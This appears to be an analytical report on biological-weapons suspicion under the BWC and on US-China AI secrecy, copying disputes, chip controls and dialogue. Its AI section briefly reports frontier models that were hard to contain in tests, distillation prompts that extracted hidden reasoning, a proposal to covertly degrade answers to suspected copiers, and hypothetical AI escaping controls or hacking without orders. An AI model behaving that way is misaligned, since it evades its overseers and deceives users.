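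China's refusal is even weaker evidence of a weapons programme. By 2023 all the American intelligence agencies had concluded that China did not develop the virus as a biological weapon. They have disagreed about whether it came from an animal or a laboratory, and the CIA moved towards a laboratory origin in January 2025, with low confidence. But an accident during civilian research, though a grave safety failure, would not breach the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC).

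Other governments responded mostly by calling for inquiries into the origins of Covid-19. Australia was among the first, in April 2020, and China's ambassador warned that Chinese consumers might stop buying Australian goods. China then put heavy tariffs on Australian barley and wine. China described the tariffs as ordinary trade measures, but few in Australia believed that. An accused state whose trade matters enough to others can therefore put pressure on its accusers, which may discourage other governments from speaking up.

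The United States also cut funding and contact. In 2023 it barred the Wuhan institute from receiving federal money for ten years after the institute failed to hand over laboratory records. The ban had little effect, because the institute had received no money from the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, since 2020. In May 2025 President Trump ordered an end to federal funding for dangerous "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen more harmful, in China, Iran and other countries with weak oversight.

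Some limits on joint research had other causes. In December 2024 the United States and China renewed their science agreement but limited it to basic research and added terms on sharing data. In April 2025 the National Institutes of Health barred researchers in China and five other countries from its restricted databases to protect Americans' personal data. Rivalry over technology would probably have led to some of these restrictions even without the pandemic.

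Chinese officials responded with a similar demand in 2021, calling for an international investigation of Fort Detrick, the army base in Maryland that once housed the American biological weapons programme.

### American findings on four countries

The American government makes its formal accusations in an annual report on arms control. In the edition covering 2024, the U.S. State Department (2025) assessed four countries' compliance with the BWC.

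| Country | American finding | Conduct cited in public | Annual declarations under the BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Has an offensive programme and violates the treaty | Renovation at a military institute; continuing secrecy about military sites | Files every year, with "nothing new to declare" about defensive research |
| North Korea | Has an offensive programme and violates the treaty | Ability to produce and genetically engineer agents; purchases of equipment abroad | One form in 1990 with nothing to report, and none since |
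| Iran | Has not abandoned its intention to do offensive research | Dual-use research at institutions with military links | Two since 2011, both incomplete |
| China | Raises concerns about current research; may not have eliminated a past programme | Toxin research at military medical institutions | Files every year, but has never disclosed an offensive programme |

The public text contains few details outsiders can check, and the department keeps some of its information classified. Its finding on China is much weaker than its finding on Russia. It concludes that China had an offensive programme from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but says it lacks the information to tell whether China got rid of the programme. If China did so quietly, it may now be in the same position as Iraq after 1991, unable to prove what it destroyed. The department adds that China can probably use public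 AI tools for work relevant to biological weapons, but the same is true of many countries.

The most visible evidence against Russia is construction at the 48th Central Scientific Research Institute in Sergiyev Posad, near Moscow, which studied viruses as weapons in Soviet times. The U.S. State Department reports that renovation costing millions of dollars continued there in 2024. That October, The Washington Post described satellite images of about ten new buildings, some with features typical of laboratories for the most dangerous viruses. Russian officials have said that the work is defensive. Vaccine and weapons research would both need such buildings, so the images cannot show whether the work is defensive.

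Russia's long silence about the Soviet biological weapons programme is harder to explain innocently. Russia has made it a crime to disclose information about the programme, and its military laboratories remain closed to foreigners more than 30 years after Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme existed. But a government at war also has ordinary reasons to keep foreigners out of military sites.

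Russia rejects the findings. In 2021, when the report stated outright that Russia had an offensive programme, a foreign ministry spokeswoman complained that it lacked conclusive evidence and called it "information noise", according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns*. The United States has responded with sanctions. In 2024 it listed three Russian government bodies and four companies over chemical and biological weapons, and penalised several suppliers under a separate law, but held no talks with Russia about the biological accusations. In the early 1990s, by contrast, American and British officials continued private talks until they secured visits to Soviet and Russian laboratories. Sanctions without talks give Russia little reason to think that opening up would get the sanctions eased.

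### The death at an anti-plague institute in 2026

On the night of 2 October 2026, Darya Shipilova, a 28-year-old employee of the anti-plague institute in the Siberian city of Irkutsk, died of pneumonia. Early reports suggested that she had caught pneumonic plague, which spreads through the air, in an accident at work. The authorities isolated about 200 of her contacts, and a local news outlet reported that several hospitals were under quarantine, according to Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026).

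Russia's health watchdog attributed the death to "pneumonia of unknown cause", while the regional governor called it "community-acquired pneumonia" and said that no accident had happened at the institute. The Atlantic Council's *Five things to know about the death at Russia's anti-plague laboratory* (2026) describes the official accounts as conflicting. Both diagnoses could be true, since doctors use "community-acquired" for any pneumonia that a patient catches outside a hospital. The term does not identify a microbe or rule out infection in a laboratory.

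On 8 October the authorities announced that they had finished checking her contacts and had found no dangerous pathogens in nearly 5,000 samples. They had also said that she was properly vaccinated and that her body contained no microbes linked to her work, but they had still not said definitively whether plague could have killed her, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Checks Following Siberian Plague Lab Death Are Complete* (2026).

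Young (2026) reported in *Russia says lab worker didn’t die of plague* that WHO wanted to know what had caused the pneumonia and why so many contacts had needed monitoring. Maria Van Kerkhove, a senior WHO official, also asked which laboratory tests the Russians had done. The United States pressed for answers too. Health officials abroad were still waiting nearly two weeks after the death, according to The Straits Times' *Inside the plague research labs at the heart of a Russian mystery* (2026).

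Even a confirmed laboratory infection would not show that Russia was making weapons. Anti-plague institutes exist to track and prevent dangerous diseases, and any health authority that suspected plague would isolate the patient's contacts. Foreign suspicion is understandable because the Soviet government also used the anti-plague network for its weapons programme. But the evidence is much weaker than it was after the Sverdlovsk outbreak of 1979, when dozens of people died near a military site.

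Russia's silence about the test results is more informative than its refusal to open military laboratories. Sending patient samples or full results to an outside laboratory would expose few legitimate secrets, so an innocent government would lose little by doing it. But the most likely thing for such evidence to reveal is an embarrassing accident, and officials often hide those.

### Russia's accusations about laboratories in Ukraine

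In March 2022, shortly after invading Ukraine, Russia accused the Ukrainian and American governments of developing biological weapons in Ukrainian laboratories. The UN's disarmament chief told the Security Council that the UN knew of no such programme. The United States acknowledged that it had spent about $200 million since 2005 supporting 46 Ukrainian laboratories and health sites. It said the work protected public health and secured dangerous samples, some left over from Soviet times.

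Russia then used the BWC's formal procedures. At a consultative meeting in Geneva that September, American and Ukrainian delegates answered its questions. Most of the governments that spoke did not support the accusation, but the meeting, which decides by consensus, could not agree on a finding. Russia took its complaint to the Security Council in November, where only China voted with it. It has also proposed that countries declare their military laboratories abroad in their annual BWC forms. According to CBW Events, its delegates were still pressing in August 2026 for talks on changing the forms to reflect such proposals.

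The American government gave Moscow new material for its accusations in June 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, released documents that her office said showed "longstanding" American funding for more than 120 laboratories in over 30 countries. The laboratories studied pathogens, some of them dangerous, according to RFE/RL's *US Releases Taxpayer-Funded Information On Biolabs In Over 30 Countries, Including Ukraine*.

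A week later Lieutenant General Alexei Rtishchev, who commands Russia's chemical and biological defence troops, presented the documents as further proof that Ukraine had broken the BWC. According to the Russian state news site Vesti, he said Russia would seek an explanation in international forums. Vesti had already quoted another Russian official as saying that Moscow could "celebrate a triumph".

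The release supports the claim that American money paid for research on pathogens, which Washington had already acknowledged in Ukraine's case. It does not show that Ukraine broke the BWC, because the treaty permits such research for peaceful purposes. Proving a violation would require evidence of a hostile purpose, such as work on delivery systems or quantities of pathogens that no peaceful project could need. Rtishchev cited no such evidence in the remarks Vesti reported. Gabbard herself wrote in March 2022 that "biolabs" and "bioweapons labs" were very different.

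In Grossman and Milgrom's account of disclosure, an innocent party clears itself by revealing what it has. That works poorly when the evidence would look the same if the party were guilty. Whether a list of laboratories reassures or alarms a government can depend on whether it trusts the list's author. Russia's use of the documents may lead other governments to conclude that publishing such lists is unwise.

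### American withdrawal from health and inspection bodies

While accusing others of secrecy, the United States has left WHO, an international body that investigates suspicious outbreaks. President Trump ordered the withdrawal on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and it took effect a year later. In the order, he blamed WHO for mishandling the pandemic, failing to reform and giving in to political influence from its members, and complained that the United States paid far more than China.

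Leaving WHO makes it harder for the United States to influence how the organization investigates the pandemic's origin or a death like the one in Irkutsk. Supporters of withdrawal can rightly point out that WHO had failed for five years to get the missing data from China and could not compel China to share it, but the United States did not get the data on its own either. WHO can at least ask as a neutral body, while China and Russia can dismiss an American request as a rival's accusation.

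Other governments responded mainly to the loss of money and influence. Argentina announced in February 2025 that it would leave too. In May the remaining members agreed to raise their dues by 20%, and China promised an extra $500 million over five years. The departure of China's accuser, the United States, may therefore give China more influence over WHO, which had itself criticised China for withholding data.

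Washington has also reportedly limited its funding for two international weapons inspection agencies (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). In February 2025 Trump had ordered a review of all international organisations to find those that act against American interests, but that reason hardly fits these two, because the State Department had itself identified both as directly advancing American security.

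In October 2026, Koblentz warned in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that the United States had halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. The halt comes just as Syria is opening up. Under Bashar al-Assad, the country declared a stockpile and let inspectors verify its destruction, but Assad went on using chemical weapons. The government that replaced him in December 2024 has begun to help inspectors clear up what remains. If the money runs out, Syria will get less help proving that its weapons are gone, and other governments will have less reason to follow its example.

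### Talks on verification and the American AI proposal

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust" (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). He also called on every country to stop developing biological weapons (The Washington Times, 2025). The following month, in a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, the United States (2025) called the speech a "wake-up call" and promised to strengthen the convention with modern tools.

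The speech surprised specialists because Washington had opposed a verification system for more than two decades. The Carnegie Endowment saw a meaningful opportunity in it. The arms control blog The Trench was less impressed, judging by the title of its piece, *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

AI could compare scientific papers, trade records, outbreak reports and national declarations, and pick out oddities for experts to examine. Annett (2026), in *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, argues that such a system would have to be purpose-built and auditable, and could not replace human judgement about whether a country had broken the treaty.

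Human judgement would still matter because AI would flag some innocent laboratories. In the earlier example of 1,000 laboratories, if AI cut the rate of false alarms from 5% to 0.5%, the list of suspects would shrink from about 52 to seven. Inspectors would have much less work, but about five of the seven laboratories would be innocent. AI also cannot analyse records that a government withholds, and an accused government would be unlikely to trust a system that its accuser had built.

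The formal talks in Geneva are about much more modest steps. A working group that the BWC's members set up in 2022 failed to adopt its final report in 2025 and had to continue into 2026. By the end of its August session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft, formally or informally. However, agreement on any part lapses unless they agree on the whole, and every member has a veto.

The draft would create one body to review new science and another to promote cooperation. It would address verification only by setting up a further group to discuss possible measures. In August delegates agreed on most of that group's topics, but still disagreed about whether its work could lead to legally binding rules. The United States was among those that raised questions about this. CBW Events' daily reports on the session record no American proposal for an AI system.

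Several governments are slowing the process. Russia and Iran objected to parts of the draft at recent sessions, and a week before the August talks their ministers agreed to work together more closely on the BWC. Only the United States opposed a compromise on how to choose scientific experts. It has also turned against the Tianjin guidelines, a scientists' code of conduct that originated in China. Guthrie, who writes the CBW Events reports, notes that the United States called for their endorsement in 2022. In 2025 it refused to endorse them unless the text also mentioned other guidelines, and in August 2026 it proposed deleting the reference to them.

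States have argued about trade for decades, and NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes it as still among the most contested questions. Some importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment and materials, while exporters want to keep the right to refuse sales that could help a weapons programme. The dispute is partly about states isolating each other, because a government that suspects a rival will want to restrict such sales, and an innocent buyer will resent the restrictions.

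The Italian diplomat who presided over the 2022 conference told delegates in August that without a deal at the last session, in December, the whole process "risks imploding". Some individual delegates have begun to wonder whether a different forum might work better. Guthrie, in his CBW Events report on the end of the August session, considers the Geneva Protocol of 1925 the obvious choice. Using it would help investigate alleged attacks, but it bans only the use of biological weapons, so it would do little about a hidden programme.

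### Pressure, defence and isolation

Since 2020, the most common response on the public record has been mild pressure. Governments have made accusations, demanded inquiries and imposed limited sanctions, but these have achieved little. China has not accepted a laboratory audit, and Russia has not opened its military sites. Russia did invade Ukraine, but it took its accusations about biological weapons to the UN only afterwards, so the war is poor evidence that suspicion of a biological programme leads to attack.

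Defensive programmes grew after 2020, though the pandemic alone could explain much of this growth. Britain's 2023 biological security strategy put spending on protection against all kinds of biological threat at about £1.5 billion a year. The Pentagon's first review of its biological defences, published the same year, cited both the pandemic and rival states' weapons programmes as reasons for change. The review is direct evidence that suspicion influenced American defence planning, but not that the United States restarted work on biological weapons.

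American policy has not moved steadily towards stronger defences either. In August 2025 the government began winding down almost $500 million of vaccine projects based on mRNA, the technology behind some of the fastest COVID-19 vaccines. A government that mainly feared a rival's secret weapons would have reason to keep a technology that produces new vaccines quickly. No public record shows why the Russian government ordered the building at Sergiyev Posad, which could be a response to fear of the United States, preparation for offensive work or both.

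Mutual isolation is clearest between the United States and China. The American ban on funding the Wuhan institute fits the definition well, because it followed the institute's refusal to provide records and Washington cited that refusal. The ban does not count as pressure, because it ran for a fixed ten years and Washington did not offer to restore funding in return for the records. The 2024 science agreement is closer to conditional cooperation, because it continued some joint research and called for better access to data in return. The American exit from WHO is harder to classify. Washington's complaint about China was one reason for it, but leaving cut American ties with the organisation seeking China's data and imposed no new penalty on China for withholding it.

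## Secrecy and rivalry over AI between the United States and China

No treaty obliges the United States or China to tell the other about its AI, so neither can shut out inspectors as Iran did. Both countries have become less open in other ways. American companies publish less about their methods and keep some of their strongest models to themselves, while China restricts the travel of leading AI staff. The two governments have also cut back trade in chips, investment and access to models. The dates of these cuts and the reasons given for them mostly suggest causes other than secrecy.

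### What the United States has closed

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld the model's size, training data and methods, citing competition and safety. In September 2024 it released a model that reasons step by step before answering, but hid the full reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying strategically important papers by six months.

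Some strong models never reach the public. In August 2026 Anthropic said it had no plans to release "Model 2", which its staff used heavily, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company said it routinely trains exploratory models for internal use. In November Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. OpenAI planned a broad release of its Astra model but at first limited the strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

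Evidence about the speed of AI research is also partly secret. METR, an independent evaluator, studied internal data from Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the missing evidence in general terms.

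METR also had access to a private version of Anthropic's August risk report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. An outside reviewer can therefore correct a company's account without publishing its secrets. But METR is an American organisation and Anthropic had the right to redact its findings, so a Chinese official has less reason to rely on them than an American official does.

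The faster AI progresses, the more a delay in releasing models hides. If a company's progress doubles in speed and it still holds back its best model for six months, its public products lag by what used to be a year of progress. A foreign government that judged American AI by the products on sale would underestimate it and would not know by how much.

The US government now also influences who can use the strongest models. In the summer of 2026 the White House flagged a security vulnerability, but Anthropic disputed its severity. Export controls then forced the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Investors and executives interviewed for Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) wanted clear rules rather than case-by-case decisions.

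### What China has closed

China's main new restrictions limit people's travel abroad. Bloomberg reported in 2026 that leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to leave the country. In September it reported that the spouses and children of some executives now needed approval too, even for short trips. Newtalk, a Taiwanese news site relaying the report, notes that this is not a complete travel ban and that the rule may not apply to every family. China had already placed similar limits on executives of state companies and some researchers in sensitive fields.

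Regulations that took effect on 15 September 2026 let Chinese officials stop citizens who have broken technology export rules from leaving the country. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian warns in The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) that outsiders will not know how China will use these broad powers until it applies them.

Chinese officials became more worried about losing technology and talent after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese-founded AI company, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually forced Meta to undo the deal, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. The travel limits therefore seem to be a response to foreign interest in Chinese technology rather than to American secrecy.

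Chinese companies have nevertheless continued to publish the strongest open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In January 2025 DeepSeek released its R1 model with a paper on how it was trained, and let users see the model's reasoning. But Alibaba offers its largest Qwen3 model only through its own service. Outsiders can test what a downloaded model can do, but they cannot learn from it what its developer is training next or how the Chinese armed forces use it.

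Commercial incentives explain much of this difference between the countries. A company that is behind can attract users by giving its model away, while a leader has more to lose if others copy it. In Ding's model of safety warnings, more advanced laboratories are also more likely to stay silent. American closure and Chinese openness are therefore weak evidence of either government's intentions. Commercial interests also affect the debate about openness. OpenAI and Anthropic have warned Washington about the risks of powerful open-weight models, and Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed laboratories would benefit from closer government scrutiny of such models.

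### Company secrecy and state secrecy

Companies hide their methods from competitors whether or not their government has a secret programme. A rival government that ignores this will read too much into ordinary commercial secrecy. Neither the US nor the Chinese government consistently distinguishes commercial secrecy from the secrecy of a state programme.

In September 2026 American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American AI models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this is a weaker charge than saying the government directed the copying. But the agencies also considered the copying a critical part of China's industrial policy, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop. A 2017 Chinese law gives some basis for American suspicion, because it requires organisations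 and citizens to assist the country's intelligence work. Anthropic gave a similar reason in September 2025 when it barred companies with majority Chinese ownership from using its models.

There are also signs that Beijing does not know everything its companies do. In September 2026 China's internet regulator was checking whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had passed users' requests to Anthropic's Claude model, according to a Gizmodo report relayed by InternetUA. If the government had arranged this, it would have little need to investigate, although an investigation could help it deny responsibility.

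Chinese officials often treat American companies and their government as one side, with some reason, since Washington forced Anthropic's models offline. In another dispute, the Defense Department stopped using Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). An American official could cite this dispute as proof that companies are free to refuse the government, but a Chinese official could reply that the government still got models from OpenAI.

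An AI company's secrecy can also leave its own government uncertain. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures for *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, and found deep uncertainty about what AI will be able to do. They argue that planning for international security requires better information from AI laboratories, much as nuclear deterrence needed technical advice from nuclear scientists. If American officials don't know how capable the next models will be, Chinese spies cannot learn it from them.

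### The dispute over copied models

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing models. Just Security, a law and policy site, traces the dispute to 2024, when Microsoft researchers saw people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service. American companies published evidence of much larger campaigns in February 2026.

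The US government took up the companies' complaint that spring. In April Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused organisations based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued the copied models' abilities might not last as American companies got better at detecting and blocking distillation. The State Department sent a cable telling diplomats to raise the issue with other governments, according to TechRadar.

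On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the American cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies specified which models each company had allegedly copied, and described fraudulent accounts, intermediaries that hid where requests came from, and prompts that made models reconstruct their hidden reasoning. This is more detail than the State Department gives in public about suspected biological weapons programmes, but much of the evidence probably comes from the records of American companies that compete with the accused.

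China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted against Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The ministry's statement defended distillation in general more than it disputed the specific claims about each company. Stan (2026) reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* that the foreign ministry dismissed the accusations as smears.

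It is unclear how much copying has helped China. Reuters reported in November that an unnamed American official called distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Better protection could restore much of the American lead if the official is right, but would only slow China down if the others are.

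The accusation counts as pressure because the agencies meant it to make the companies stop, but they did not ask China to open a hidden programme. They also suggested that American companies subtly alter the answers their models give to suspected copiers, without telling those users. This would be a mild form of sabotage, and some innocent customers would probably get worse answers too.

Copying can also get around a rival's secrecy, as espionage did for Soviet physicists. OpenAI began hiding its models' reasoning in September 2024, and the agencies say DeepSeek's organised copying campaigns began late that year. The timing suggests that DeepSeek may have been responding to this secrecy, but it had commercial reasons to copy strong models anyway. When American companies discover copying, they have another reason to hide their work.

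### Chip export controls

In October 2022 the US government restricted the sale to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them. It said China was using such technology to modernise its armed forces, including in supercomputers for weapons design. A month earlier Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, had said the United States must "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. The controls came five months before OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 and years before the reported travel limits in China, so they cannot have been a response to either.

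China's opacity still mattered. American officials argued that Chinese companies and armed forces shared technology so closely that exporters could not be sure chips sold to a civilian buyer would stay in civilian use. In Vaynman and Volpe's terms, military and civilian uses were hard to tell apart.

American officials visit foreign buyers of sensitive goods to check how the goods are used, and China had been delaying these visits. In October 2022, the Commerce Department warned that it would tighten restrictions on companies if their governments kept blocking checks. China's commerce ministry then began to cooperate, and that December the United States removed about two dozen Chinese organisations from its list of buyers it could not verify. A specific threat gained access within weeks, but allowing a visit to one buyer of sensitive goods is a much smaller concession for China than opening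 an AI laboratory would be.

Later US decisions fit less well with fear of a hidden programme. In December 2025 President Trump said he would let the American company Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the revenue. Supporters argued that such sales would keep China dependent on American technology. A government that thought China was close to a decisive strategic advantage would be unlikely to allow those sales.

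Most of the chip controls are better understood as a way for the United States to stay ahead by slowing China down than as pressure or mutual isolation. Neither of those definitions fits neatly, because Washington did not offer to lift the controls in return for openness or present them as a response to China ending openness it had once allowed.

### Racing and its stated reasons

Both governments say they are competing over AI, but they mostly cite capabilities they can see. The White House titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race* and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. These would be reasons to compete even if the rival kept nothing secret.

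The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 describes military AI as a race to be won through speed. It says the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfectly aligned AI, meaning systems that may not reliably do what their users intend. It also aims to give the armed forces the latest models within 30 days of public release. That deadline is tied to American companies' releases rather than to intelligence about a Chinese programme.

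The Pentagon had linked an earlier programme more directly to China. In August 2023 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks announced Replicator, a plan to field thousands of autonomous weapons and vehicles within two years. She said it would help overcome China's biggest advantage, its mass of ships, missiles and people. This is good evidence of arms racing but weaker evidence of a response to secrecy, because satellites can count ships.

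China's 2019 defence white paper warned that the country faced risks from "technology surprise" and a widening technological gap, and called for more investment in modernising its armed forces. The reference to surprise suggests that China feared advances it could not see, as well as the gap it already knew about. However, the warning covered military technology in general and came before American companies became so secretive about AI.

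China wanted to rely less on foreign chips well before the American export controls of 2022, but the controls made this more urgent. In May 2024 the Chinese government and state banks set up a fund of 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) for the semiconductor industry. American restrictions encouraged this competition more than American secrecy did.

### How the two countries are cutting ties

The United States has restricted American investment in some Chinese AI, chip and quantum computing companies since January 2025. The government said American investors could help China's armed forces by providing expertise and contacts as well as money. AI companies have also restricted access from China. OpenAI began blocking users there from its developer service in July 2024, and Anthropic tightened its own access rules more than a year later.

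China has increasingly restricted American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoors" in its H20 chip, citing American proposals to make exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Officials later discouraged Chinese companies from buying some of Nvidia's products, and Reuters reported in November 2025 that new data centres with state funding could use only Chinese chips. Huawei's site at Horinger is an example of the shift to Chinese chips.

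The dispute over the H20 shows how verification can increase suspicion. A Chinese buyer could see a chip that reports its location as a foreign spying device, and a government that already wanted to promote domestic chips could use that fear to justify doing so.

Scientific contact has also narrowed, though less consistently. In May 2025 the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, promised to "aggressively revoke" visas of some Chinese students, including those in critical fields. Three months later President Trump said that 600,000 Chinese students would be welcome. Rubio's statement reflects concern about security, while Trump's reflects the money that foreign students bring. Neither was a response to China closing its own laboratories.

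### How far secrecy drove these steps

| Step | Main reasons given in public | Was it a response to the rival's secrecy? |
|---|---|---|
| American chip controls, October 2022 | Chinese military use | Partly, because officials could not separate civilian from military use |
| American limits on investment, January 2025 | Help for Chinese armed forces | Little |
| China's preference for its own chips | Dependence on American suppliers and fear of hidden functions | Partly, but export controls mattered more |
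| Pentagon AI strategy, January 2026 | Staying ahead as commercial AI advances quickly | Little |
| American accusation of copying, September 2026 | Extraction of American companies' capabilities | Little, although the alleged copying was covert |
| China's travel limits, 2026 | Loss of technology and sensitive information | Little |

In the two cases marked "partly", the doubt was about how a product would be used or what it might contain. No step in the table followed a public claim that the rival had a specific hidden AI programme. Visible progress often seems to have mattered more than secrecy. WYSU (2026), an American public radio station, noted that Washington promised to crack down on distillation just as China was narrowing the gap with the United States. Even when China's AI companies revealed more, their success could alarm American officials.

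Public statements don't fully reveal officials' motives, because officials may have secret intelligence about hidden programmes and prefer to justify their decisions with facts they can discuss. Decades after the decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, archives showed how much guesswork had influenced it. The public record so far shows that secrecy was not needed to start most of these measures, but not how much it added to the fear behind them.

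### Whether China is running the same race

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) through a project modelled on the wartime atomic bomb programme. Critics, including the journalist Garrison Lovely, pointed out that the commission's report offered very little evidence that the Chinese state had a comparable project.

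Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that limits on their industry and the government's own priorities lead Chinese developers to compete in ways other than building the most powerful model. China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 supports this view, because a country can pursue the policy's goals without having such a model. The policy aims for the use of AI devices and agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and emphasises manufacturing, science and public services.

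Some Chinese companies want to build the most powerful models. DeepSeek's founder has said the company's goal is AGI, and in September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive described artificial superintelligence as the eventual aim. The government's 2017 national plan also aimed to make China a leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. Even if the government mainly wants AI for its factories, it may still welcome a breakthrough by a Chinese company.

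The chip shortage makes China's intentions harder to judge. If Chinese companies concentrate on cheap, useful models, they may do so by choice or because they cannot get enough chips to compete at the frontier, and US officials would struggle to tell which. Easing export controls would lead to a closer race if the chip shortage is the reason. But if the companies' focus reflects Beijing's priorities, treating China as determined to race could push it to do so.

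In RAND's model, a small loss of confidence in a rival's restraint can sometimes start a race. A modest overestimate of China's ambition could therefore change American policy. A modest overestimate of American ambition could likewise change Chinese policy, since Chinese officials hear statements like the one by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". Analysts interviewed for CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned the same month that the race could drive humanity "off a cliff".

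### What the two governments have offered to disclose

Officials from the two countries held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. This statement of principle was useful, but neither side had to reveal anything to show that it was complying. Unofficial talks began earlier. In Brookings' *From Geneva*, R. David Edelman draws on seven years of such meetings and describes shared concerns about AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological threats.

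At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi's governments agreed to start new talks on AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former American officials argued the talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. This argument may persuade sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Beijing a reason to reveal little in the talks.

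Before the September talks, the United States wanted to discuss monitoring AI-directed cyberattacks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US, China Gear Up For Mid-September AI Safety Talks* (2026). On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work (Lim and Kok, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, 2026). He added that the next meeting might take place in two months.

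China's account of the September exchanges was warm but vague. China Daily called them "candid, in-depth and constructive" in *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The commerce ministry had already said that China was willing to hold professional discussions on the basis of equality and mutual benefit. China did not offer to disclose anything specific in either statement. Trump and Xi's summit in Washington then ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026).

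The American proposal covers accidents and attacks but not the most important secrets. Bessent did not offer to report large training runs, unreleased models or the speed of AI research. A notification system could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for example if an AI agent broke into another country's computers without orders. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, told Lim and Kok that the system would only require the two countries to accept that they are vulnerable to the same dangers, not to trust each other first.

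Reporting an incident could also reveal progress, as in Ding's model. If a government reports that an AI system has escaped its controls and found a new way into secure networks, its rival learns that such a system exists. Ding's remedy, a confidential channel to defenders, would not help here because the government would be reporting directly to its rival. Governments might therefore report incidents involving well-known AI systems but not secret ones.

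A contact line also helps only if the other side answers. American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. In February 2023 China declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, considers the notification system achievable but questions whether the two governments would use it effectively. He also notes that it excludes private companies, which would often be the first to know of a problem.
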